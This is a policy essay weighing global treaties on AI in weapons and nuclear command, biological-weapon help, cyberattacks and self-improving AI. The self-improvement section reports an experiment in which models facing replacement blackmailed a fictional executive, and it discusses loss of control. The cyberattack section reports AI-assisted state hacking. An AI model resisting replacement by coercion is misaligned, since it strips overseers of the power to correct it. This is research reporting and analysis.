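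Supporters argue that states should act before armies come to depend on the weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Their best proposal, in a working paper by the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. That would exclude bridges and lorries, which become military objectives only because of how the enemy uses them. Under this rule, machines would not have to make the hardest judgements, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender, and almost no civilian benefit would be lost.

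Opponents reply that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whoever or whatever chooses the target. Autonomy is also very useful because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a country defending itself against a larger army may be unwilling to give up drones that can finish an attack alone. Checking compliance would be difficult because the same drone can run software that requires human approval or software that doesn't. An inspector might find a button for human approval but could not know whether soldiers would have to press it in wartime.

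A ban on using AI to target people looks justified, since the harm is real and it is fairly clear what the ban would cover. It is not yet feasible by consensus. Its supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the military powers, as Canada and others did on landmines, but South Africa and South Korea have warned that this would leave countries following different sets of rules. A treaty without Russia or the United States would still protect some civilians, but few governments at war would keep to it if the enemy did not.

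The same danger is gravest when AI is used in nuclear command, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order a launch. A nuclear war started by mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, but there is no public evidence that AI has ever brought one close. It is easier to show how AI could do so. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had already filtered the data and classified the attack as genuine, an officer with a few minutes to decide might have been less willing to overrule it.

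In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on this danger, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that guarantee this, but it is not binding. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

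This does not mean that those states want machines to launch missiles. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes as China's first such statement. France and Britain have gone further and promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision, which would include assessing a warning. The United States probably voted against the 2025 resolution more because it opposed international control than because of its nuclear policy. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it feared a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology".

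The best argument for a treaty is that nuclear powers would give up little, since several of them say they do not want what it would ban. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of nuclear war would therefore justify the treaty.

The best argument against a treaty banning fully automated nuclear launch is that nobody could verify compliance, since no government will open its nuclear command systems to a rival. Sceptics can also argue that declarations are enough because each state already has a strong reason to keep its own weapons under control. That is mostly true, but a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want retaliation to be automatic. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose. Other states would have an interest in ruling out a fully automatic version, and a declaration gives them little protection.

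### Help with biological or chemical weapons

Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, whether or not AI helped to make them. A 2004 Security Council resolution also requires every state to outlaw terrorists' attempts to acquire them. But no treaty requires an AI company to test whether its model gives dangerous help in making these weapons, or to protect the model from theft.

No publicly known biological attack has depended on AI, and test results are mixed. In April 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

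Being able to answer questions about laboratory work does not mean being able to do it. That summer the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to some of those involved in making a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

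The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but much better ones have appeared since. It recorded only nine successes, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. It also did not test trained biologists who lack one particular skill, and AI might help them more than it helps beginners.

Specialised AI models can also design biological material. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had made working viruses from genomes written by AI. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. The result shows that the design step is possible, but it does not show that anyone could use AI to make a human disease more dangerous.

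Biological and chemical weapons should be judged separately on scale. A nerve agent does not reproduce, and the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. An engineered virus could spread worldwide. Nobody could recall the virus after its release, or the weights of a dangerous model after its developer had published them.

A treaty could require developers to test their models, keep the weights of dangerous ones secure and report failures. Inspectors could check part of this by putting their own questions to the models, if the companies gave them access. A treaty could hardly ban the dangerous knowledge itself, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question.

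GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that almost no government disputes this danger. It cites Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who said in May that Washington and Beijing would create a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The article promotes a proposal for a global compact and may make agreement look closer than it is, because states that share a fear can still disagree about who inspects whose companies.

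Supporters mainly argue that one careless developer endangers everybody. A country could attract AI companies by requiring no safeguards, and any resulting epidemic would spread beyond its borders. Opponents reply that laboratory work is still the hard part of making a weapon, as the trial suggests. They would rather control materials and screen DNA orders, and they worry that strict filters on AI would slow medical research. These are good reasons to include DNA screening in an agreement, but not to leave models untested. Testing and security would cost little compared with even a small pandemic, so the case for a treaty covering this use is strong despite the mixed evidence.

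### Large-scale cyberattack

Of the four uses, cyberattacks have the clearest victims. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A year later, an attack forced Britain's welfare ministry to take some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

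According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham also said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise may partly reflect changes in detection, because investigators often cannot tell from outside whether a hacker used AI.

The best-known evidence on ability concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding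 flaws. This is more worrying than the reverse would be, because a defender who finds a flaw can repair it, whereas skill at exploiting flaws is more useful to an attacker.

On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders a short head start.

Large cyberattacks are tangible, immediate and highly probable, but they are usually reversible and so far have not been catastrophic. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did roughly $10 billion of damage to companies around the world, and most had their systems running again within weeks. A long power or water outage across a large area would be much worse. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according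 to the same Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Banning AI that can hack makes little sense, because defenders need the same ability to test their systems. A workable rule would have to forbid attacks on certain targets, such as hospitals and power grids. States accepted such a norm in 2015, but it was voluntary and did not stop the attack on Ukraine's grid that December.

IISD reports that in 2025 a UN working group agreed by consensus to create a permanent forum on cybersecurity. Russia, Iran and their allies used the talks to press for a binding treaty. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), successive drafts lost their references to the law that protects civilians in war. A separate, binding UN convention on cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but it deals with criminals and evidence, not attacks by states.

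Supporters of a new treaty can argue that ten years of voluntary norms have failed, and that AI will let many more groups carry out attacks that once needed a skilled team. Opponents argue persuasively that a treaty would be hard to enforce, because there is no stockpile to count and a state can work through criminals and deny involvement. Western governments also suspect that Russia wants a treaty to control information, and Russia's record gives them reason to doubt its promises.

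On this evidence, a ban on AI hacking tools would do more harm than good. It seems more promising to impose a narrower duty on developers to give defenders early access to any model with a new level of hacking skill, as Anthropic did voluntarily. The United States took a small step in this direction in June 2026, when an executive order created a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine some models for up to 30 days before release.

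### AI that builds more capable AI

The fear about self-improvement is that AI systems will take over AI research, with each generation building a more capable one until people can no longer understand or control the result. Companies already use AI for much of this work. In a letter to Burnham in November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

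The institute also said it was highly uncertain, and its letter combines two kinds of evidence. The trend in ability is well measured. The time horizons METR measures are doubling every few months, and OpenAI's agents have become much better at real research tasks. The evidence that such systems would escape control is weaker. In June 2025, Anthropic put 16 leading models in a simulated company and told some of them that they were about to be replaced. Many of them blackmailed a fictional executive to prevent it. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options and knew of no such case in real use. The experiment shows that a model can act against its operators, but it is little evidence of how often this would happen or whether people could stop it.

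If people lost control of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than themselves, the harm could be irreversible and as large as any harm can be. Nobody has observed such a loss of control, and scientists disagree widely about how probable it is. Cyberattacks are almost the opposite case, because their probability is high and the harm has been limited.

The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wrote for If Anyone Builds It. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft limits the computing power used in training. The table lists its rules alongside the time that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips,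 the largest group the draft would leave unmonitored, would need to reach each limit at their full theoretical speed.

| Training run | Draft rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 operations | No oversight | Up to about 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Report in advance; a new agency can refuse or pause it | About 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned | More than 2 years |
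| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned | More than 73 days |

Real training reaches perhaps 40 per cent of the chips' full speed, so the last two times would be about five years and about six months respectively. The main limit therefore fits the size of the unmonitored groups quite well. The limit on further training fits less well, because a patient group with 16 chips could exceed it within a year without coming under the monitoring rules. MIRI says all these numbers are guesses and would need more study.

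Anyone with a larger group of chips would have to move it to a declared site within 120 days. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun some of the declared work to confirm what the chips were doing. If they suspected a secret site, the host state would have to admit them within 24 hours. Such an inspection would need only a majority vote of a 15-member council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto.

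Some of this could work, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips and a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. But 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so the inspectors would have to cover many universities and ordinary companies as well as the tech giants.

Better methods would let developers do more with fewer chips, so the draft would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training, and forbid people to publish or teach it. Officials could monitor where former AI researchers work and live. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had not joined.

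That last provision is the hardest to defend. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never accepted it, and most lawyers would not regard training an AI model as an armed attack that justifies self-defence. If the target were in a nuclear-armed country, a mistaken strike could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI answers that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so a treaty that outsiders could ignore would be useless.

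"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that the danger is speculative. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. An asteroid strike is unlikely but not speculative, because astronomers can estimate its frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for people to adapt. They also argue that restricting AI to a few approved bodies would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Progress since 2025 has weakened their argument about how fast AI will spread more than their argument against restricting it.

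The two sides differ mainly over what the treaty would achieve, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that MIRI's treaty would cost the world $20 trillion in lost benefits, and that human extinction would kill eight billion people, each valued at $1 million, for a loss of $8,000 trillion. If the treaty removed half the risk, it would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above 0.5 per cent. If it removed only a fiftieth, because important states stayed out or people trained models in secret, that probability would have to be above 12.5 per cent. And if enforcement made a major war more likely, the treaty might not be worth having at any probability. So somebody who takes the danger very seriously can still reject this draft.

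Many leading AI scientists consider the mechanism plausible enough to pass a minimum standard of evidence. That supports preparation more clearly than an immediate ban. States could start tracking chips and developing inspection methods so that they could still impose a limit later. MIRI is working on such smaller steps but doesn't recommend stopping at them, because it doubts that the danger will become clearer in time. Opponents would have less reason to object, since tracking chips sacrifices few of AI's benefits. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would pause development only after a failed audit, is another compromise of this kind.

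### What the recent pledges commit anyone to

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced limits that AI must never cross. Their examples of what to prohibit included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. The call is not binding, and as of early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement.

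The United States and China have talked more than one might expect of rivals. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel is useful in an emergency, but it does not restrict what either country builds. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes President Trump as insisting that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

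The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

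An oral promise between states can be legally binding. In 1933 an international court held Norway to a statement its foreign minister had made in conversation about Greenland. But the states must intend to be bound, and the promise must be clear enough to apply. Nothing public suggests that the states intended to be bound here, and Bessent's wording is so loose that a general who ordered an invasion and then let machines choose every target would arguably have complied.

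Britain has the most ambitious plan. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027, and Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
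- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Nobody could yet say whether a company or a state had broken these rules. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards, which may make the rules more precise. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the compact will take. The G20 normally works through declarations, so the compact will probably be soft law if it succeeds.

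It also needs the United States. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham could go ahead with a smaller group, but that group would leave out the country with the most advanced AI companies.

### The uses compared

None of the four uses clearly has all five of Thierer's properties, and no binding worldwide rule written specifically for AI covers any of them. The table has two columns for weapons because the answers for nuclear command differ so much from those for battlefield use.

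| | Weapons: on the battlefield | Weapons: nuclear command | Biological and chemical help | Large-scale cyberattack | AI that builds more capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly probable? | Yes, already in use | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, already happening | Disputed |
| Tangible? | Yes, but few confirmed cases | Known mechanism and past false alarms | Mixed test results | Yes, with known victims | Tests and trends |
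| Immediate? | Yes | Unknown | Possibly | Yes | Possibly within a few years |
| Irreversible? | The deaths, but not the practice | Yes | Yes, if a pathogen spreads | Mostly not | Yes, if people lose control |
| Catastrophic? | Not so far | Yes | Biological, possibly; chemical, rarely | Not so far | Yes, in the worst case |
| Can a treaty define it? | Yes, as a ban on targeting people | Yes, for the decision to launch | Yes, as duties on developers | By target, not by tool | Only indirectly, through computing power |
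| Can others check? | Poorly | Hardly at all | Partly, with access to models | Poorly | Large data centres, but not research |
| What have states done? | Two more years of talks | Declarations and a UN resolution | Banned the weapons, but not the AI help | Voluntary norms, a UN forum and crime treaties | Declarations and a planned compact |
| Best case for a treaty | Armies do not yet depend on them | It would cost almost nothing | One careless developer endangers everyone | Voluntary norms have failed | There may be no second chance |
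| Best case against | Useful in defence, and existing law applies | Nobody could verify it | Laboratory skill is the real obstacle | Defenders need the same tools | Speculative danger, drastic enforcement |
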